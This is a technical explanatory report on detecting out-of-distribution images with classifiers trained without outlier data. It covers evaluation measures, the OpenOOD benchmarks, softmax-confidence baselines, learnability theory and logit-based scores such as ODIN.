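# Out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers without outlier training data

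## What does it mean for an image classifier to detect an unfamiliar image?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an image belongs to none of the classes a classifier learned. An image classifier gives every image a label from a fixed list, so a network that sorts photographs of animals will label a photograph of a car as some animal. OOD detection adds a warning that the label is probably meaningless, so that a person can look at the image or the system can fall back on a more cautious rule. Images that belong to the learned classes and are the same kind of data as the training set are in-distribution (ID).

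The same problem is also studied under the name open set recognition. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), who built the benchmark suite *OpenOOD*, say the two fields have the same motivation and differ only in how they test. Open set researchers split one dataset by class. For example, they might train a network on six of ten classes and check whether it rejects images from the other four. OOD researchers train on all the classes in a dataset and take their unknown images from other datasets.

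### From an image to a score

CIFAR-10, a standard small dataset, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that run from airplane and bird to ship and truck. Suppose someone gives a CIFAR-10 classifier a photograph of a green apple. The network passes the pixels through its layers, and the last hidden layer produces a vector $h$ of a few hundred numbers, the features. A final linear layer turns the features into ten logits, one for each class: $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$ come from training. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

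$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the apple gets a logit of 4 for frog, 0.5 for bird and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 54.6 for frog, 1.65 for bird and 1 for each of the others. They add up to about 64.2, so the probability of frog is 54.6 / 64.2, or about 85%. The ten probabilities must sum to one, with none set aside for "something else". The 85% therefore means that the frog logit is well above the other nine, not that the apple looks much like a frog.

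A detector needs one number per image that tends to be higher for unfamiliar images, and a cut-off. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, write it as a rule on top of the classifier, with a score $S$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{OOD}), & S(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 \ (\text{ID}), & S(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

A simple choice for $S$ is one minus the highest softmax probability, which gives the apple a score of 0.15. With $\tau$ at 0.10, the detector flags the apple, along with every genuine CIFAR-10 image on which the classifier is 90% confident or less. With $\tau$ at 0.30, the detector accepts the apple and the classifier labels it a frog. The right value of $\tau$ depends on how harmful a missed apple is compared with a false alarm. The classifier must still correctly label the images that pass the detector.

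Zhang and colleagues also define "out-of-distribution" (OOD), having found no definition in earlier work. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability mass lies where the other has practically none. Both distributions are over pairs of an image and its label, so a car is OOD for an animal dataset because a car labelled "car" never occurs there. Their formal objective for a detector is a low open space risk, which is the share of the probability mass accepted as in-distribution (ID) that is actually OOD. That objective alone would favour a detector that accepts a few obvious cats and rejects everything else. Researchers mostly report measures that also count the rejected ID images.

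### New classes and altered images

The apple is an example of semantic shift because its true class is not on the list. A dog in fog or a charcoal drawing of a dog is an example of covariate shift because the true class is on the list, but the image looks unlike the training images. *ClusterMine* (2025) lists camera variations, background changes and style shifts as typical sources of covariate shift. Researchers use "OOD" for both kinds of shift, which causes a lot of confusion. Those who study "OOD generalisation" test whether the classifier still labels the foggy dog correctly, and a classifier could do well at that while mislabelling every apple as one of the classes on the list.

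Zhang and colleagues think a detector should not flag a foggy image of a dog if dogs are one of the classifier's classes. A person sorting dogs from cars would not mark a blurry dog as unknown, and a system that withholds its answer on every flagged image would discard a label that may well have been correct. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends flagging in some cases. Covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task ill-posed even though the classes have not changed, and the naturally occurring artefacts in its experiments substantially reduced the classifiers' accuracy. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because the first concerns whether the class is new and the second concerns whether the prediction is reliable. The formal definition does not settle the matter either. Read literally, it makes a charcoal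 drawing of a dog OOD too, if the training distribution contains no drawings.

OpenOOD defines an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its true class is not one of the classes the classifier can predict. This report uses OOD in that sense unless it names another kind of shift.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold for each by running them on a mix of ID and OOD images and measuring how well the scores separate the two groups. Ten made-up scores for a CIFAR-10 classifier, sorted from least to most suspicious, are enough to calculate the two usual measures by hand.

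| Image | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | ID | 0.02 |
| Ship | ID | 0.05 |
| Horse | ID | 0.10 |
| Apple | OOD | 0.15 |
| Truck | ID | 0.20 |
| Mountain | OOD | 0.40 |
| Bottle | OOD | 0.55 |
| Deer, half hidden | ID | 0.60 |
| Tulip | OOD | 0.70 |
| Handwritten digit | OOD | 0.80 |

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random OOD image has a higher score than a random ID image. Five OOD and five ID images make 25 pairs, few enough to count. The apple scores higher than three ID images (cat, ship, horse), the mountain and the bottle higher than four each, and the tulip and the digit higher than all five. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 of the 25 pairs, which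 gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for a detector that guesses.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, instead measures performance at one strict threshold. If the OOD images are the "positives", meaning the images to be found, the detector must flag at least 95% of them. With only five, that means all of them, so the threshold has to drop to the apple's 0.15. The detector then also flags the truck and the deer, two of the five ID images, so FPR95 is 40%. If the ID images are the positives, the detector must accept at least 95% of them, again all five, so the threshold has to rise above the deer's 0.60. The detector then also accepts the apple, the mountain and the bottle, three of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 60%.

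The 40% and the 60% describe the same detector. One is the false alarm rate and the other is the miss rate, but papers use the same name for both. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positives, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) did in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Many other papers count ID images as positives, including Yang and colleagues' first version of OpenOOD and, more recently, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies that cite one another switch between the two computations without saying so.

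AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. If we swap the classes and reverse the score, the same 21 pairs are still ordered correctly, so AUROC is safer to compare across papers. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that a third common measure, AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), changes with the choice of positives and with the size of the samples.

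### Outlier exposure and the ways around it

A direct way to make a classifier unsure about unfamiliar images is to train it on some. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outlier exposure (OE). They take a classifier $f$ with $k$ classes, whose outputs $f_c(x)$ are the softmax probabilities, and train it further on two streams of images, labelled ID images and unlabelled outliers, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{OE}}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\right]$$

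The left term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the true class gets a high probability. The right term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier, which is smallest when all classes get the same probability. With ten classes, the minimum is $\log 10$, about 2.30. If the apple above, at 85% frog, were in the outlier set, it would contribute about 3.71, and training would push its probabilities towards 10% each. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images, which they judged small enough to leave classification accuracy nearly unchanged. For their CIFAR classifiers, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR.

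The method's two drawbacks are that somebody has to collect the outliers and remove any that belong to ID classes. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues started from 800 ImageNet categories and had to discard 203 that were too close to CIFAR's classes. They supply no outlier training set for the full 1,000-class ImageNet, partly because it is hard to find images that do not overlap with the test outliers.

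The other drawback is that the collected outliers may not resemble those that arrive later, which Hendrycks and colleagues grant are hard to predict. They found that the choice of outlier set matters. Training on noisy copies of ID images did not help the network detect new kinds of outlier, and CIFAR-10 images barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. But the resemblance need not be close. A classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis after they exposed it to natural photographs. Size, realism and above all diversity seem to matter more than resemblance, so the drawback is most serious when no large and varied image collection is available, or when the expected outliers are subtle variants of the known classes.

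Three families of methods need no collected outliers. Post-hoc scores require no special training. They compute $S$ at test time from a trained classifier's logits or features, sometimes by comparing the features with stored features of the training images. Methods that build native confidence change the training by using a different loss, an extra output, or synthetic outliers made from ID data or noise. At test time, they get the confidence from a single network's ordinary forward pass. A deep ensemble combines the outputs of several networks trained separately on the same data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists $M$ times the training and $M$ times the computation per image for an ensemble of $M$ networks.

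### The OpenOOD benchmarks

For years almost every paper chose its own test images. OpenOOD is the main attempt to compare the methods on the same benchmarks. The 2022 version by Yang and colleagues had nine benchmarks, one from industrial anomaly detection, four from open set recognition and four for OOD detection. Its ID datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Version 1.5 dropped MNIST as an ID dataset, added a 200-class subset of ImageNet that takes less compute to train on, and went online with a public leaderboard in June 2023. It also fixed a serious flaw in the first version, where the outlier training set shared classes with the OOD test sets, so a method like OE could train on classes that were later used to test it.

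Each benchmark pairs one in-distribution (ID) dataset with several out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. It divides the OOD datasets into a near-OOD group, whose images are hard to tell from ID images, and a far-OOD group, whose images are easier to tell from them.

| ID dataset | ID test images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
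| CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200-class subset | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | 45,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The CIFAR benchmarks group datasets as near or far by their content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet show objects, like CIFAR-10, while the far sets contain digits (MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN), surface patterns and scenery. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection, so a detector has to recognise the change of class with little help from differences in image quality or framing. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out two popular datasets whose resizing artefacts make detection trivial.

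ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is unclear what would make an unknown class semantically near, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for the detectors that existed in 2023. The harder datasets, labelled near-OOD, are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that its makers picked by hand. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were not in the far-OOD group in the first version of the benchmark but are in version 1.5, so near-OOD figures from the two versions are not comparable.

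The protocol also specifies the networks. On CIFAR and ImageNet-200, the standard classifier is a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained for 100 epochs, and each result is the average of three training runs. On ImageNet-1K, post-hoc methods run on published pre-trained networks, mainly the larger ResNet-50. Tuning uses a separate set of OOD validation images whose classes do not appear in the test sets. The main results are a near-OOD AUROC and a far-OOD AUROC, each an unweighted average over the datasets in its group.

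Two further benchmarks, on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, use what Zhang and colleagues call the full-spectrum setting, which adds covariate-shifted images to the ID side of the test: ImageNet-C, with 15 types of corruption such as blur at five severities each; ImageNet-R, with the known classes in other styles; and ImageNet-V2, a fresh sample of ordinary photographs of the same classes. A detector must accept a blurred photograph of a dog, a known class, and still reject an unknown animal. The OOD images are the same as in the standard setting, so for a given detector any difference in AUROC between the two settings comes only from the added ID images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is among the recent papers that test on both full-spectrum benchmarks.

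## What can a classifier trained only on known classes tell about unknown ones?

A classifier trained only on known classes has seen no examples of anything else, so any warning about an unknown image has to come from something the network learned for another purpose. The obvious candidate is the highest softmax probability, such as the 85% that the imaginary CIFAR-10 classifier gave to "frog" for a photograph of an apple. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether this number tends to be lower for unknown images. Their score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is

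$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x)$$

The score costs nothing extra, because the classifier computes the probabilities anyway.

### The baseline experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a small fully connected network on MNIST. For unknown images, they used random noise, photographs of 397 kinds of scene (SUN), handwritten characters that are not digits (Omniglot) and printed characters (notMNIST).

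| Trained on | Unknown images | AUROC | Average MSP on the unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |

In the last row, the MNIST network is on average 91% confident that random noise is a digit, yet the AUROC is 90% because the network is usually even more confident about real digits. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a confidence of 91% can be a warning sign if real digits mostly get 99%. That 91% is still badly misleading as a probability that the network is right.

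The MSP also helps with failure detection, or flagging any input that the classifier will get wrong, including images of known classes. It separated correctly classified from misclassified test images with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. An image with a low MSP may therefore belong to an unknown class or be a difficult picture of a known one.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". It describes their baseline as still "nontrivial to surpass" five years after their paper.

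### Why confidence tends to fall on unknown images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that the softmax confidence baseline reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% across datasets and networks, where chance is 50%, even though nothing in the softmax layer makes it unsure about unfamiliar inputs. They also report that methods built to capture this kind of uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute the baseline's performance to two side effects of ordinary training.

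The arrangement of the known classes in feature space can help a classifier detect unknown ones. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$, and training tends to give these vectors similar lengths and spread them evenly, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is about $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. For three classes, that angle is 120 degrees. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, this arrangement minimises the training loss. It also leaves a large region between the classes where confidence is low. To test whether this region matters, they trained a small network on three MNIST digits, either letting the weight vectors move or freezing them in various positions. Accuracy was around 99.5% in every case, but the network was good at detecting images of clothing only when the weight vectors were free to move or were frozen in an evenly spread arrangement.

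The other side effect is that the network filters out whatever does not help it tell the training classes apart. If we leave out the small offsets, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert \cos\theta_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the features $h$ and the weight vector $w_c$. An unknown image usually contains few of the patterns that the network looks for, so $h$ tends to be short. Where some of the patterns do occur, they tend to occur in unusual combinations, so $h$ does not point squarely at any class. Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula, which treats the weight vectors as perfectly spread and of length one:

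$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\max_c\cos\theta_c\right)}}$$

With ten classes, an image with $\lVert h\rVert = 10$ and a highest cosine of 0.9 gets an MSP of 99.96%. Halving the length of $h$ lowers this to about 95%, and also lowering the cosine to 0.5 brings it down to about 70%. The formula is deliberately crude, but it explains how a layer that wasn't trained to detect unfamiliar images can still give them lower confidence.

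Pearce and colleagues also tested the filter on its own. They shrank MNIST images to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence all contained traces of the digits.

### Confidence far from the training data

The filter gives no guarantee. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier can be highly confident about inputs that are far from anything it was trained on. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$, including networks with convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling. Most standard image classifiers of the time, including ResNets, were of this kind.

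Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside any one region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z(x) = Vx + a$. Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later, and because there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the lead of class $k$ over class $c$ is

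$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_c)\cdot x + (a_k - a_c)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$. Let $k$ be the class for which $v_k \cdot x$ is largest. Its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the constants stay the same, so its softmax probability approaches 100%. If the lead over each of nine other classes is $0.5\alpha$, the probability of $k$ is about 15% at $\alpha = 1$, 94% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.96% at $\alpha = 20$.

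The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network will hardly ever violate. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit, and it holds for almost every $x$, the exceptions being exact ties. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not help, because a larger $\alpha$ offsets the division. By contrast, Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training points, because its logits approach zero there.

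Images do not meet the third condition because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to them. They still tried the construction, scaling random noise by $\alpha$ and finding the smallest $\alpha$ at which a normally trained network was 99.9% confident. The median was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN. After they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset still got more than 95% confidence. So it is easy to make valid images that get very high confidence, but these images are very odd. If you scale uniform noise by 8.1 and cut it off at 1, about 88% of the values are at the maximum.

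The same CIFAR-10 network was less confident on photographs of unknown things. Its average confidence was 95% on its own test images and between 74% and 80% on four sets of natural OOD images, which gave AUROCs of 85% to 87%. On noise that Hein and colleagues had optimised to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC was 3.5%, far worse than guessing. The theorem is therefore a serious concern for anyone who expects hostile or corrupted inputs, but a weak guide to how a classifier responds to ordinary photographs of new kinds of object. Pearce and colleagues similarly note that scaling a training point is the most obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional diagram, but doubt that a digit with magnified pixel values should count as one.

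They also tried to measure how much of the error on natural images comes from this extrapolation. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small datasets and used the other four as OOD data. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, a close relative of the MSP, had an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score based on the density of training features around the new image's features reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation and to genuine ambiguity between known classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, meaning that the network maps known and unknown images to the same place. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 2.0 and 17.5 points. The estimate for overlap is probably too high, because it includes any error in their density estimate. Still, overlap seems to be the bigger problem on these benchmarks, and no score computed from the final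 features can separate images that overlap.

Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned had almost no overlap, with a density score close to 100%. But the test was to distinguish satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves from one another, which is among the easiest OOD detection tasks.

### What is learnable without examples of the unknown

A better network or a better score might reduce the overlap. Learning theory asks whether any method could be sure of success. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the extended version of the 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, set the problem up as follows. Test images come from a mixture

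$$D = (1-\pi)\,D_{\text{in}} + \pi\,D_{\text{out}}$$

with an unknown share $\pi$ of OOD images. The learner sees $n$ labelled examples from $D_{\text{in}}$ and none from $D_{\text{out}}$, and has to output a rule that assigns each image to one of the $K$ known classes or to an extra class for everything else. The risk $R_D$ of a rule is its expected loss on the mixture. Detection is learnable for a given set of mixtures and a given set $\mathcal{H}$ of rules if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

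$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n) \quad\text{for every } D \text{ in the set}$$

where $S$ is the training sample and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough data the algorithm gets close to the best available rule, whichever mixture it faces. Fang and colleagues also give a version with AUROC in place of risk.

Guarantees of this kind can hold for every distribution in ordinary supervised learning, but not in OOD detection. Suppose some of the known images are blurred. The best rule rejects blurred images if most unknown images are blurred too, but accepts them if all the unknown images are sharp. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can do well in both, however many images it gets. Fang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible when known and unknown images can overlap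 like this, and under some further conditions even when they never overlap.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the second result. It distinguishes between uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every case in the set, and non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm always succeeds eventually but may need far more data in some cases than in others. A lack of overlap does not guarantee even non-uniform learnability, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many arrangements of the unknown data. If the learner accepts inputs between its training points, it may accept unknown data, and if it rejects them, it rejects most of the known data. The paper's counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This set of rules is very simple by the usual measure,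 so the counterexample refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that such simplicity would be enough. If $\pi$ is the fraction of test images that are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below $\pi(1-\pi)$ in every case without overlap. This limit is 25% when half the test images are unknown.

Further assumptions restore learnability, though not every plausible one does:

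| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown data do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | If the known data also lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes at a limited rate | Yes | If the known data also lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the known data fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
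| The same, and the known data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

In the second row, if a gap of width $\tau$ separates known and unknown data, the learner can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. It never accepts an unknown input, and with more examples the balls cover more of the known data. The limited rate of change in the third row works similarly, since it prevents a lot of unknown data from lying very close to the known data.

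Pixel values are bounded, so the limit on size is no obstacle for image classifiers, and Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly in both content and style from the known ones. But covering a space of 3,072 pixel values with small balls could take an astronomical number of examples. They also show that, for fully connected networks and when known and unknown images don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR size, so this guarantee too may only take effect at sample sizes nobody will ever have. A gap between the features of known and unknown images would be more useful than a gap between their pixels, but relying on features brings back the problem of overlap. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting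 one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that practical detectors do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst cases lack.

### Uncertainty, distance and unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the whole approach is flawed. Their example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that then receives a picture of an airplane. Training only rewarded the network for features that separate cats from dogs, so if the airplane has one of those features (a pointed shape where a cat would have an ear, say), the network may confidently label it a cat, even though it looks nothing like either animal. The softmax probabilities measure how unsure the network is between cat and dog, and the distance to the training features measures how unusual the image is in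 terms of cat-dog differences. Neither quantity is the probability that the image shows something other than a cat or dog.

Li and colleagues showed that a classifier can mistake new classes for known ones and known classes for new ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested whether a distance score could separate dogs from these classes, its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to tell dogs from cats and gave them nearly the same features. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks. The reverse error can happen when an image of a known class has more than one plausible label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and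 colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, logit-based scores had AUROCs of about 60%.

To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. Even this "oracle" made errors on a difficult set of new classes, and its AUROC was still more than 5% short of perfect with the largest network, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. A non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so calling this shortfall irreducible, as they do, is too strong. A second test seems more informative. Restricting a distance score to the most useful directions in feature space improved its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. A designer who does not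 know what the unknown images will look like therefore cannot choose the directions in advance.

Li and colleagues then go through the usual remedies:

- **Combining both kinds of score.** Adding the MSP to a distance score helped on textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on new ImageNet classes.
- **Outlier exposure (OE).** It improved detection on most OOD datasets for a CIFAR-10 network, though not on MNIST, which looks little like the natural images used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes.
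- **An extra class for unknown images.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but did poorly on hamsters and mice.
- **Larger networks and more data.** Across 54 networks, better classifiers were generally better detectors. Some of the largest gains came from networks whose pre-training data included the source of the OOD images, so the "unknown" classes were not entirely new to them.
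- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These measure how far the plausible models disagree. With unlimited ID data only one model remains plausible and the disagreement vanishes, although unknown images still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew.

The argument about ensembles is the least convincing of these. The experiment varied only the last layer over fixed features, whereas the members of a deep ensemble train separately and can learn different features. Their predictions may still differ on unknown images long after they agree on known ones.

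The larger objection is that detectors built on the "wrong" questions score far above chance. An AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against scenery is hard to reconcile with calling their premise "fundamentally flawed", if that means useless. A quantity can differ from unfamiliarity and still correlate with it, and the filtering effect is one reason it often does. The clearest failures in the paper also come from networks trained on two or three classes, which does little to encourage varied features. Li and colleagues grant that pre-training on many classes generally helps.

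Yet a detector with a respectable AUROC can accept most OOD images. Li and colleagues evaluated the MSP score on 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. Similarly, in older results by Hein and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 85% against images of house numbers but accepted 78% of them at a threshold set the same way.

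Nor is it clear that the right question has an answer. Li and colleagues want future methods to try to estimate how likely an image is to be OOD. By Bayes' rule this probability is

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of known and unknown images. Training data from the known classes carry no information about $\pi$ or $p_{\text{out}}$, which is the same gap that makes detection unlearnable in general. Every detector that uses only known classes has to fill it with an assumption. For the MSP, the assumption is roughly that unknown images seldom contain the distinguishing features of a known class in a familiar combination. That is a fair bet for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network looking at scenery, and a bad one for a network that knows only automobiles and trucks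 and is looking at a dog.

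## How do post-hoc scores use a trained network's logits?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the differences between logits. If we add the same number to every logit, every exponential grows by the same factor, and the factor cancels in the division. The logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) therefore give the same MSP:

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+2e^{5}} = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+2} = \frac{1}{1+2e^{-5}} \approx 0.987$$

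The log-sum-exp (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials) is about 10.01 for the first set of logits and 5.01 for the second. If known images tend to have higher logits overall, a score that depends on this overall level can separate images that have the same MSP.

Several scores take more from the logits than the MSP does. Here are their values for four invented images and a network with three classes:

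| Image | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | MSP | Average gap | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | 5 | 10 | 10.01 | 1.86 |
| B | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | 5 | 5 | 5.01 | 1.86 |
| C | 7, 1.7, −8.7 | 0.995 | 10.5 | 7 | 7.00 | 1.38 |
| D | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 6 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.68 |

The average gap is the mean difference between the highest logit and each of the others. A high GEN value suggests that an input is out-of-distribution, as does a low value of any of the other scores. The MSP cannot distinguish A from B, and it gives C and D the same value to three decimal places.

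### Temperature and input perturbation

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", changes both the softmax and the image. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide all the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$S(x;T) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T=1$, this score is the MSP. Liang and colleagues often used $T=1000$, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. Image C then scores 0.3357 and image D 0.3347, a tiny difference, but only the order of the scores matters.

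The temperature matters because the ordinary softmax pays attention almost exclusively to the closest competitor. For image C, the cat logit contributes $e^{-5.3}$, about 0.005, to the denominator (relative to the dog's 1), and the truck logit contributes practically nothing. At a high temperature, the exponentials become almost linear, so all the classes count equally:

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j (z_{\max}-z_j)}$$

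The score then ranks images by their average gap, which is 10.5 for C and 6 for D. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. For a photograph of a dog, the cat logit was close to the dog logit, while the car and truck logits were far below. For an image from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was high and the others were close together. At moderate temperatures, a further term lowers the score of images whose logits are widely spread, as those of known images tend to be. This term shrinks as $T$ rises, and in Liang and colleagues' experiments the benefit of raising $T$ levelled off above about 100.

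*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes using a large temperature, much larger than those used to make probabilities match error rates, as a return to logit space. The return is only partial because the level common to all of an image's logits cancels at any temperature, and images A and B have the same average gap.

ODIN's other step moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the score:

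$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

The detector then uses $S(\tilde{x};T)$. For a small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues found that this sum is usually larger for known images than for unknown ones, even when both start from the same score, so the perturbation widens the difference between their scores. A very large $\varepsilon$ makes detection worse because the linear approximation no longer holds.

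In its original tests, ODIN was much better at detecting images from a different dataset than new classes from the same dataset. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. On cropped Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN cut a DenseNet's FPR95 from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3%. But when Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unknowns, FPR95 only fell from 84.1% to 81.1%.

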